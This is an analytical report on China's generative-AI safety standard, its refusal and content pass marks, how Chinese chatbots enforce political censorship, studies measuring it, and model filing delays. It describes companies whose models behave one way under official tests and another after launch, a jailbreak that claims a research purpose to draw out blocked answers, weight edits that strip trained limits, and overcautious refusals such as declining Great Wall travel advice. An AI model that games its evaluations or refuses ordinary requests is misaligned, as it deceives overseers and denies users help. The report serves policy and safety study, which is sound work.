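The 5 per cent limit on refusals of permitted questions forces developers to train models that can tell a forbidden question from a merely delicate one. Without it, a useless model that declined every question could easily pass. It would refuse all the forbidden questions, and it would do very well on the content test because a polite refusal rarely contains subversion or defamation.

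The permitted questions must cover thirteen subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. Nine are China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs" (the official term for people who died for the nation or the revolution). The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.

The standard doesn't explain this choice. The authorities may want models to spread the official account of China, which a model can't do if it refuses to discuss the political system. The list may also be meant to catch overcautious models, which are most likely to refuse too much on subjects close to forbidden ones. The list follows the first two groups of risks quite closely. For example, China's system and history are close to subversion, and gender and age are close to discrimination. Both explanations are probably right, because a tester worried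 only about usefulness would still choose borderline subjects but would probably not single out martyrs.

The rule makes political control harder for developers. They can block a question about the Tiananmen crackdown, but they must answer a question about China's political system without violating core socialist values. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* cites a July 2024 Financial Times report that engineers had to find acceptable replies to questions such as whether China has human rights. The models' answers do not always follow the official line. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked whether China violates human rights, and one Chinese model answered with a plain "yes".

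The limit also seems to matter mainly during testing. The same Financial Times report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, says the CAC limits how many questions a model may decline in its safety tests. Yet Semafor's *China intensifies AI censorship* (2024) noted that some chatbots rejected most questions that mentioned Xi Jinping. According to Eulerpool's retelling, a developer in Shanghai explained that models have to respond during the tests but nobody pays attention after launch, so some companies banned the subject. A model with such a ban could even pass the company's own test, because the company writes the questions and none of the thirteen subjects requires one about Xi.

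Specialised models get an exception. The developer of a medical assistant can leave Chinese history out of the permitted questions, but must then include it in the forbidden ones. The assistant can't answer the history questions that seem safe and refuse the rest.

### What the averages hide

All these pass marks are averages, so a model can fail badly on one risk and still pass. Suppose a company builds the smallest allowed bank of forbidden questions, with 500 in total and 20 on promoting terrorism. If its model answers all 20 and refuses the rest, its refusal rate is 96 per cent, above the required 95. A sample of 300 questions would contain about 12 of the terrorism questions on average, and the model could answer up to 15 and still pass, so it would pass roughly nineteen times in twenty.

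The content test is less strict. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on each of the seven risks to individuals' rights, or 140 in total. A model could answer all 140 badly, for instance by falsely accusing real people of crimes or giving dangerous medical advice, and still score 93 per cent if its other answers were clean. It would almost always pass, because a random sample of 1,000 questions would produce about 70 bad answers and the limit is 100.

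The overall score can hide political failures in the same way, although each one lowers the score more because of the higher minimum of 50 questions. Failing every question on incitement to subversion lowers the score by only two and a half percentage points. A model could fail four of the eight risks in the first group completely and still score exactly 90 per cent on the full bank. The CAC seems very unlikely to approve such a model, so officials must enforce political limits largely through their own tests, with the published pass mark as little more than an entry requirement. There is no comparable reason to think that officials make up for the weak testing of harms to individuals.

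A larger question bank does not solve the problem by itself. If a company writes 10,000 questions but only the minimum of 20 for each of the seven risks to individuals, those risks make up 1.4 per cent of the score. The language requirement has the same weakness. The bank has to cover every language the service supports, but there is no minimum number of questions for each, so a model could do very badly in a less common language without much effect on its total score.

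An average also gives every failure equal weight. A reply that insults people from Henan province and a reply that explains how to build a bomb each count as one bad answer. This might be acceptable for offensive content, where harm builds up over many answers, but it makes little sense for dangerous instructions, because an attacker may need only one usable answer.

A pass mark for each risk would fix much of this. Researchers have already built suitable question banks from the same list. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) introduced CNSafe, which has 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, an average of 100 for each risk. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) used the 31 risks to compare ten Chinese models. But these are research tools, and the standard still has only an overall pass mark for content.

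CNSafe also has a second version that adds typical jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's training. The standard's own tests do not require jailbreaks. Bit Wise points out that a model could pass even if it refuses a direct question about Tiananmen but answers when the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation. According to Bit Wise, commercial Chinese chatbots resist a trick that simple, partly because services often close a conversation after a refusal. But the pass mark does not measure how well a model resists repeated attempts, which people with dangerous aims are the most likely to make.

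### Checks with no political purpose

Several provisions would make sense even in a country without political censorship. A company must regularly inspect its model for backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) and deal with any it finds. It must audit its code and the open-source software it depends on. It must also keep its training systems separate from those that serve users, which reduces the risk of data leaks.

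Once the service is running, the company must monitor what users type for attacks, including attempts to steal data and injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in the input to take control of the model. It must also have an emergency plan and fix the problems that monitoring uncovers.

After an "important" update, which the standard does not define, the company must repeat its safety assessment, but it carries out the new assessment itself.

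One section covers models that run on a user's own device, which matters for the phone services that have recently completed filing, such as Apple Intelligence. Users must activate the service through an official channel, and the provider must send security patches and remind people who have not updated for a long time. The device must also have a keyword filter and keep a log that the provider can upload or the user can export. The patches protect users from attackers, while the filter and log can also extend political control to a phone that is offline.

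For high-stakes uses such as medical information and automatic control, a company must have protections that suit "the level of risk and the scenario". This is potentially the most useful safety provision in the document, because it ties the company's duty to the harm a mistake could cause. It is also among the vaguest, because the standard sets no acceptable failure rate for a medical assistant and lists no protections for a system that controls machinery.

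In general, political and discriminatory risks have numerical tests, while assessors check technical risks by reviewing documents. For backdoors, an assessor looks for a detection method and records of its use, but the suggested procedure doesn't include planting a backdoor to see whether the company's method finds it. The assessor also confirms that records exist after each important update, but doesn't test whether the update made the model more dangerous. These checks could identify a company that has done nothing, but they can't show whether a company's methods work.

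That may be changing. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact.

### What changed after February 2024

TC260 released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* in October 2023 and finished the technical document in February 2024. It published a draft national standard that May and completed the final version in 2025. The five groups of risks and the main thresholds barely changed between the technical document and the final national standard.

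The most significant loss for deployment safety was a sentence about long-term risks. In its February 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that generative AI could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. Bit Wise noticed that the May 2024 draft had removed the sentence, and the final standard does not restore it.

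The practical effect was probably small. The 2024 document did not include any of these dangers among its 31 risks or set a test or pass mark for them, so a company could comply fully without testing its model on pathogens. Still, the document was written to guide filings, and it at least gave compliance staff a reason to think about the subject. TC260 now covers such dangers in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

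The drafters removed some political provisions as well as safety provisions. The 2024 document required companies to steer their models towards "positive" content and banned training on information that China's cybersecurity rules block. Neither provision is in the 2025 standard, although other parts of it still exclude most of the same material. The drafters also dropped a duty to assess whether a company's chip supply was secure and stable.

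Another deleted clause required companies that build on someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to use one that had completed filing. Bit Wise found that some people read this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. Some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned such a model enough. The deletion removed the apparent ban from the standard but left the limits on application registration in place.

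The 2025 standard strengthened technical security in some ways. It added backdoor checks and a section on devices. Its list of malicious inputs includes adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong, while the 2024 list consisted mostly of ordinary attacks on websites. But the 2024 document put all its thresholds in the main text and labelled its list of risks normative, meaning part of the requirements. The 2025 standard has a higher rank but presents most of the same numbers as guidance.

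### Who checks the numbers

A company can run these tests itself or hire an outside agency. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially nobody hires one. So the same company trains the model, writes the questions, judges the answers and reports the score. Nothing in the suggested method stops it from drawing a new sample after a bad result or training the model on the test questions.

Officials limit this freedom by running their own tests and, apparently, by asking for higher scores. Bit Wise cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells content-compliance services, as saying that provincial offices of the CAC often want more than the published minimum. NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent on forbidden questions instead of 95.

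At 97 per cent, two points higher, a model can answer at most 9 forbidden questions in a sample of 300. The model described above, which answers every question about terrorism, would now usually fail.

NetEase has a commercial reason to make compliance sound demanding, and its account predates the final standard. But one of its subsidiaries helped draft the 2025 text, so it knows the subject well. Its account also fits what an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024. The employee said the company failed its first official test, never got a clear explanation and had to ask its competitors what to change. The company would have had less to guess if officials had applied just the published minimums.

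The public can't check the results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. Many of the other models probably went through private tests, including those in the standard, but an outsider can't tell whether a model scored 90 per cent or 99, or which risks it failed.

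## How political limits are built into models and how strong they are

A company can enforce a political limit while training a model, while the model is answering, or after the answer has reached the screen. Chinese chatbots combine all three. People who download an open-weight model get any refusals trained into it, but not the filters, which run on the company's servers.

### One question on its way through a chatbot

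A Chinese company begins limiting its chatbot's answers about what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989 when it chooses the training data. Under the 2025 standard, it should drop sources with too much forbidden material and filter the rest. It may also use text that others have cleaned. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a curated collection meant to improve models' Chinese and keep their training material ideologically acceptable.

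Filtering the training data doesn't seem to remove a subject completely. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI edited Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B to stop it censoring, and the edited version gave substantive answers to most of the questions that the original had evaded. Interpretic describes only a targeted change to the model's parameters, with no added training on history, so the original model probably already contained the information. The anoni.net community's *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), which reports the test, adds that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct.

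Next, the company fine-tunes the model on example questions with approved answers. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* says developers have to do this to get through the CAC's procedure. The model learns to decline such questions or give the official position. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows the result unusually clearly because it normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that on many Chinese political subjects, R1 left the reasoning blank and went straight to a prepared response. It declined to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

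When the user sends the question, an input filter checks it for forbidden terms and may block it before it reaches the model. ChinaTalk describes services that then force the user to start a new conversation. A developer using DeepSeek's API may instead get the error message "Content Exists Risk".

The question might contain no forbidden term, so an output filter also checks the reply. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports real-time censorship in a test of three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. The testers wrote in Chinese but set their accounts' location to New York, so the companies do not seem to limit these controls to people in China.

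The last layer targets the user. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested the services by hand and found censorship of single responses, whole conversations and accounts. A service might delete an entire conversation or suspend a user who keeps asking blocked questions.

These layers also block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

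### Telling a trained limit from a filter

The simplest way to find out where a limit is built in is to download the model and run it without the surrounding service. Any limit that remains must be in the weights, the trained numbers that determine a model's answers. Naseh and colleagues report that R1's political limits persist in local copies. Willison (2024) had already relayed similar findings about Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2, so R1 was probably not the first such model, although Naseh and colleagues believe it was.

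Researchers can also ask the same model the same question on different services. In 2024 ChinaTalk found that Chinese models answered differently on Hugging Face, an American site that hosts open models, than on Chinese platforms. If the weights are the same, the difference must come from a filter or from hidden instructions the service gives the model.

Neither method works on a closed model that only its developer runs, so researchers look at the form of the refusal. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from several countries to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They attributed error messages and refusals that recurred word for word to a filter. They attributed refusals with varied wording to training, because a model chooses its words partly at random. They had a better check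 for Google's Gemini, because they could switch its optional filters off and on.

The rule about repeated wording can lead an outsider to mistake a trained refusal for a filter. R1's trained refusal is a fixed sentence, and one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers gave exactly the same one.

Many services have limits both in the model itself and in a separate filter. SpeechMap, a public research project, found in May 2025 that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models widely censored criticism of China. According to anoni.net, the company's closed Qwen-Max also returned many API errors, which SpeechMap took as a sign of an extra filter. CAC officials can check the model's own limits more directly with their unfiltered test accounts.

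### Refusals that every model shares

A model can refuse a question that mentions China for reasons that aren't political. Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global censorship", where R1 and models from other companies all refuse, from "local censorship", where only R1 does. Requests for instructions on making explosives or breaking into a computer fall under global censorship, while a question about the Dalai Lama normally falls under local censorship.

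Confusing political censorship with ordinary safety refusals can badly distort a result. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 per cent of them. Many were harmful requests with some Chinese politics added, so counting R1's refusals of these prompts as political censorship would have attributed the effects of ordinary safety training to Chinese political controls.

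They therefore built their own set. They took subjects from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They threw out questions that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept only the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 answered 97.3 per cent of these with an official-sounding text and openly refused the other 2.7 per cent, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

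The method is useful for separating safety from conformity because it requires no agreement on what counts as political. Its weakness is that it defines harm by what American developers' models refuse. If all three American models refused a question out of political caution, the method would classify the question as unsafe and remove it from the set. If a Chinese model were the only one to refuse a dangerous request, it would look politically censored. This second mistake is unlikely with these prompts, which all concern Chinese affairs, but it would matter in a wider test.

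### How much the models censor

Pan and Xu made the most careful comparison of Chinese and foreign models. They used 145 questions about events censored on Chinese social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They wrote the questions in June 2023, before DeepSeek's models existed, so they can't have chosen questions to make DeepSeek look bad. They asked nine models every question in 100 separate conversations.

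When asked sensitive questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five foreign models, all American, refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, such as official regulations and well-known leaders, so the Chinese models' refusals were not just a result of being worse at answering questions about China.

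The results on accuracy are less clear. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the figure for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 per cent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Censorship could have caused that error, but models also invent facts about non-political subjects.

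Researchers can also measure censorship by looking for material that appears in a model's reasoning but not in its answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed and 20 control topics unrelated to China. For 12 of the sensitive topics (1.9 per cent), R1 returned an error or a blank. For another 72 (about 11 per cent), its reasoning addressed the topic but its answer used none of the topic's keywords. The failures were most common on questions about the legal system, politics and history. Questions about technology and the environment had none, and neither did the 20 controls.

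Twenty controls is a small sample. If R1 dropped ordinary topics as often as sensitive ones, it would still drop none of the 20 about one time in eleven. But a finer measure, the share of keywords in the reasoning that also appeared in the answer, showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "policy" were often missing from R1's real answers. This evidence is weaker because two models can word the same thought differently, and V3 has political limits of its own.

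With the results for DeepSeek side by side, the problem of definition is obvious:

| Test | DeepSeek model | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | R1 | Error or blank reply | 1.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | R1 | Answer contained none of the topic's keywords | 11% |
| Pan and Xu | DeepSeek, 2025 | Refusal | About 36% |
| Naseh and colleagues | V3 | Refusal or official text, on prompts that R1 censors | 13.4% |
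| Naseh and colleagues | R1 | Refusal or official text, on 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive subjects | Above 90% for 86 of the 96 subjects |

The studies use different questions as well as different definitions. A model has many safe ways to answer a request to "comment on this social issue" but few to answer a direct question about a jailed dissident. Naseh and colleagues would count an answer that recited Beijing's position on Taiwan as censorship. The same answer would pass Qiu's keyword test as long as it mentioned Taiwan, and Pan and Xu would not count it as a refusal.

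Newer tests are designed to assess the whole answer. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published results for 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers between 17 and 41 per cent of the time. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

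Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies, so it profits when buyers distrust Chinese models, and it used its own grading system to judge whether answers were balanced. It did publish its method and sample answers, so others can check them. Among the non-Chinese models it tested for comparison, France's Mistral Small gave balanced answers 92 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 only 70 per cent. An unbalanced answer therefore does not prove Chinese censorship, and the difference between Claude and the best Chinese model is about as large as the spread among the Chinese models.

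Interpretic AI also has something to sell, or at least to promote. It asked the original Qwen3.8-27B the Pan and Xu questions in Chinese, and another language model judged that 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions, or 87 per cent, were censored. anoni.net notes that Interpretic did not name the judge or mention any human checks, and that no third party had repeated the test by 1 November. The figure may well be right, but it is not directly comparable with Pan and Xu's refusal rates, which came from searching short replies for stock phrases.

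In October 2026, Ozerov of Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported large differences between Chinese developers' models. Vals scored hundreds of answers for "pro-China lean" on a scale from minus one to plus one. This lean includes agreeing with official narratives and siding with government authority. R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max leaned furthest towards Beijing, while MiMo V2.6 Pro, also Chinese, leaned slightly less than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and tended to endorse official positions instead.

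The Vals scale has its own flaw. It scores praise for the Chinese government from "a Western liberal-democratic perspective", so an accurate statement that flatters Beijing could raise a model's score. Vals also has an interest in showing that buyers need tests, though it has no obvious reason to prefer one country's models.

Most of these studies find that Chinese models censor more than foreign ones on the same questions. They don't support a single figure for how much more, because a model that refuses fewer questions may have learned to recite official positions instead.

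Official Chinese positions also appear in answers about other countries. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) found that Chinese models' answers on human rights or surveillance sometimes repeated Beijing's language about not interfering in other states' affairs. Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States and got a fairly balanced description, followed by a defence of China's internet controls as a means to social stability.

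Political training of this kind can work against safety. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when researchers asked DeepSeek about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, its answers supported suppressing protests by parents and justified limits on press coverage to avoid "unnecessary social panic". A health official who relied on that advice would silence the people most likely to report that children were being poisoned.

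### Why the language of the question matters

The larger studies mostly find that Chinese models are strictest in Chinese. Pan and Xu got more refusals in Chinese than in English from every model they could compare, including American ones, although the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Ozerov also found that answers in Chinese were more favourable to Beijing. SpeechMap found that Qwen3's censorship was most thorough in Chinese, present in English and patchy in Finnish.

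R1 appears to show a similar pattern. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6 per cent in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. The English rate was 100 per cent because the researchers had kept only prompts that R1 censored in English. The lower rates for Korean and Farsi may partly reflect that selection, but they also suggest that DeepSeek trained the limits mainly in Chinese and English.

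Several smaller tests found the opposite. A tester whose results Willison relayed in 2024 got over 80 per cent fewer refusals from Qwen 2 in Chinese than in English. Its successor, Qwen 2.5, however, was more restrictive in Chinese, complying with most of 50 requests for criticism of China in English but only about half in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* found that Qwen's English answer to a question about international opinion of China was closer to the leadership's priorities than its Chinese or Danish answers.

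*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) goes further and suggests that Chinese companies deliberately aim propaganda at English speakers. Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English, and Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 each passed one fewer in English than in Chinese.

This is weak evidence for such a strong claim. With ten questions, even DeepSeek's gap could be due to chance. An answer also fails automatically if it contains phrases such as "One China principle", even when it is only explaining Beijing's position, and English-language explanations of the dispute often use such phrases. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, graded the answers himself, with a second reader for the doubtful ones.

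Language may matter partly because a model treats it as a clue about the user. Ozerov tested this by telling models which country the company using them was in. Some gave answers more favourable to Beijing when told the company was in mainland China than when told it was in the United States. The form of the question and the setting matter too. Requiring a yes or no changed some results substantially, and Chinese models leaned less towards Beijing when Vals ran them inside software for coding agents. Even small differences in wording can change the answer. Qwen 2 called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China" when asked about its political status, but described it as self-governed since 1949 when the tester just asked to hear about Taiwan.

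The trained limits thus cover many subjects but are fairly weak. R1 censored nearly every sensitive subject that Naseh and colleagues tried, yet many Chinese models answer differently when the language, the wording or the supposed employer changes. Outside developers have also largely removed the limits by retraining or editing models. Interpretic did this, and Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes an attempt to do so with the same Qwen model.

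### How another model can inherit the limits

Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, a method called distillation. This is much cheaper than having people write the answers. If the stronger model refuses to discuss Taiwan, its refusals may end up in the training data.

Naseh and colleagues tested how many censored examples it takes to make a model censor a topic. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples mixed with some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers in the training data, the model gave censored answers to 95.5 per cent of 200 other questions about Taiwan. With ten, the figure was 82 per cent, or 98.5 per cent if all ten used the same flat refusal. The model's scores on mathematics and science tests changed little.

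As the researchers added more censored examples to the training data, the model also censored other Chinese subjects more often. It increasingly answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics without reasoning first. Those answers weren't necessarily wrong, but a company that used this training to suppress one topic would also change how its model handled unrelated ones.

An important limitation of the experiment is that the student model came from Alibaba and may already have had some tendency to censor discussion of Taiwan that the new examples only strengthened. Repeating the experiment with an American or European student model would show how easily this tendency passes to a model that never had it.

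DeepSeek's own distilled models show that a model trained on a censored model's output does not automatically inherit the censorship. The company trained six smaller models, built on Qwen and Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples from R1. Naseh and colleagues gave each of them all 10,030 prompts, and none censored more than 0.3 per cent. Presumably very few of the training examples touched on Chinese politics. This result contradicts Ko, who cites Naseh and colleagues' paper as evidence that R1's censorship transfers to its distilled models.

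Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 was developed outside China, but Aleph Alpha found the Party line in 17 per cent of its answers and attributed this to the training data. According to Jarvis AI, about 3,500 of the model's 9.3 million training records came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. That is roughly one record in 2,700, a far smaller share than in the Taiwan experiment. These records could still explain the result, since very few others may have dealt with Chinese politics. But Jarvis AI rightly treats this explanation as Aleph Alpha's interpretation, and confirming it would require retraining the model without those records.

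Inheritance could be common if it works this easily. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that in July 2026 China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though the ministry said this during a dispute in which the claim served its interests. Developers also build directly on Chinese weights, which is a simpler route to inheritance. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that 39 per cent of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 started from Qwen. Ozerov notes that even versions retrained to reduce Qwen's lean sometimes return to it.

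### Is regulation the cause?

Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids the content that Chinese models avoid, which is the obvious explanation for why they avoid it. A model might also avoid it because its training text was already censored, or because its developers are more careful than the law requires.

Censored text clearly has some effect. *The Register That Trained the Chatbots*, by yaqil, summarises a study of state media in training data that Hannah Waight and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. The study found that about 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public training set, came from articles scripted by the Party's propaganda authorities or from a Party study app. For text about Xi Jinping or the Party's central bodies, the share was between 8 and 24 per cent.

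Waight and colleagues also gave an open-weight model extra training on such material, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to satisfy the CAC. Chinese propaganda can therefore slant a model without any AI regulation.

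Refusals are much harder to explain this way. A model could learn to praise the Party from news articles, but those articles don't contain refusals to discuss a subject. Pan and Xu argue that censored Chinese text should mainly affect answers in Chinese, so it can't account for the large gap that remains in English. This argument is good but not conclusive, because what a model learns from Chinese text can also affect its English answers. The smaller gap on less sensitive topics is stronger evidence, though it could also be the result of a developer just being cautious.

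Caution certainly plays a part, since models under the same law behave so differently. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. V3 censored only 13.4 per cent of the prompts that R1 censored, but this exaggerates the contrast because the researchers had selected those prompts for R1. Markets may also matter. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 prominent people and found that Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home.

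Developers are cautious partly because of the rules. Because the CAC keeps its test questions secret, a sensible company blocks more than the law requires. If the state repealed Article 4 but kept its other powers over the internet, much of this caution would probably remain.

The direct evidence that regulation shapes political limits is strongest for filters. Pan and Xu quote the CAC as saying that, in a 2025 campaign, companies such as 360 improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. For trained limits, the evidence is more circumstantial. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with by far the fewest refusals, was the only one of the four released before the Interim Measures took effect. But it also had academic origins, which might explain its openness just as well, and the draft rules had been public since April 2023. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish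 a causal link.

They also overstate the scope of the Measures when they describe them as requiring government approval of every Chinese model before release. Article 2 covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. It does not require Alibaba to make a model refuse questions from someone who runs it on a laptop in Berlin. The model most likely refuses anyway because training a separate version for export costs money.

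The best test would compare the same model before fine-tuning, when the company first submitted it for filing, and after it passed. If refusals on political subjects rose sharply after officials sent the model back, but refusals on harmless and dangerous subjects did not, censored text and the developer's own caution would not explain the change very well. Researchers could also compare a filed model with a version that the company trained on the same data but never offered in China. None of these studies had access to such versions, but the companies have them, and the CAC has tested at least some.

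On current evidence, regulation very probably explains the filters and most of the outright refusals in Chinese services. How much of the official phrasing it explains is less certain, because models can learn some of that phrasing from state media in their training data, even without CAC rules.

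## How the rules affect when and where models are released

The rules also affect when a model comes out and who can use it first. The CAC's review appears to delay first launches in mainland China, especially those by foreign companies. It seems to delay new versions of services already reviewed much less, and it has almost no effect on models that a company offers only abroad or publishes for download.

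### What the filing totals show

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) put the number of filed generative AI services at about 190 in August 2024. The total had reached 796 by 28 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, and Sabio gives 988 for 30 June. The CAC counted 1,245 by 31 October.

| Counted up to | Filed services | New filings a month since the previous count | Registered applications | New registrations a month since the previous count |
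|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – | – | – |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | about 34 | 481 | – |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 48 | 598 | about 29 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | about 64 | 955 | about 89 |

The pace rose by about a third between the last two periods. Reviewers may have become faster, more companies may have applied, or this year's campaign against unfiled services may have pushed existing products into the system. Registrations grew even faster, so much of the recent growth comes from products that call someone else's model.

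These totals do not show how long applicants waited. If 64 services complete the filing each month and the queue stays the same length, a two-month wait means about 128 applicants are in the queue and an eight-month wait means about 512, but the CAC would announce 64 a month in both cases. Estimating the wait requires application dates or the number of pending cases, and the CAC's announcements include neither.

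The totals do not show refusals either, so a company that passed on its fourth attempt looks the same as one that passed on its first.

They are also a poor guide to the most advanced models, because a niche customer-service bot counts as much as Alibaba's main chatbot. Once a service has its filing number, its developer can apparently replace the underlying model without going through the filing process again, since so few updates lead to an amended filing. An established developer may therefore release several models under one filing, while a newcomer waits for its first.

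### Ernie Bot and Apple Intelligence

Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but limited early access to invited users. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months later. The date probably depended on government approval rather than on when the product was ready, because several other Chinese chatbots opened the same day, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect.

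At most part of the five and a half months was spent in review, because Baidu was still improving an unfinished product and the CAC did not publish a draft of the rules until 11 April. Companies were waiting for a new system to start, so the episode is weak evidence of how long an applicant waits now.

Apple's delay is more recent and much longer. The company released the first Apple Intelligence features elsewhere in October 2024, but the CAC did not announce the Chinese filing until July 2026. Pandey (2026) reported in *Apple clears biggest hurdle to bringing Apple Intelligence to China* that this removed the main obstacle. Apple still could not launch, because it also needed network access permits from the industry ministry to put two of Alibaba's models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, on iPhones. News of those permits came in October, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December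 With iOS 27.3* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com.

Developers in mainland China began testing Apple Intelligence features on 4 November, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple confirmed a December release without the new Siri AI. Apple's image generator will also be missing and its text generation limited, according to the ChinaTechNews.com report. It is unclear whether regulators objected to the missing features or Apple left them out for its own reasons.

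Regulation clearly explains much of the delay in releasing Apple and Alibaba's AI product in China, but the content tests may explain little of it. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the companies' application had stalled at the CAC as trade tensions with Washington grew. If so, officials held back the product for more than a year at least partly for diplomatic reasons.

Foreign companies also face extra steps that their Chinese rivals mostly avoid. Sabio's list includes finding a suitable Chinese company to apply, obtaining internet licences, documenting training data collected overseas and persuading the owner of a foreign model to help with the paperwork. A company that starts on these only after finishing its product may find that its model or corporate structure prevents it from completing the procedure.

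There is little evidence on how long ordinary applicants wait. Sabio says a full filing can take several months, particularly if officials ask for repeated tests and changes. He says a common cause of delay is a safety assessment that describes a control that is missing or ineffective in the test version. Beijing advertises an average of two months. Each source has an interest in its own figure, but both may be right, because Beijing offers applicants more help than most places do and may start counting later in the process.

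### Chips and commercial choices

A launch can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the CAC. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which can leave a developer without enough computing power to train or run a model. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese technology company Huawei.

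A chip shortage does not slow all developers equally. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes Chinese developers moving to much larger models despite the American restrictions, helped by lower costs and eager investors. They were also competing hard on price.

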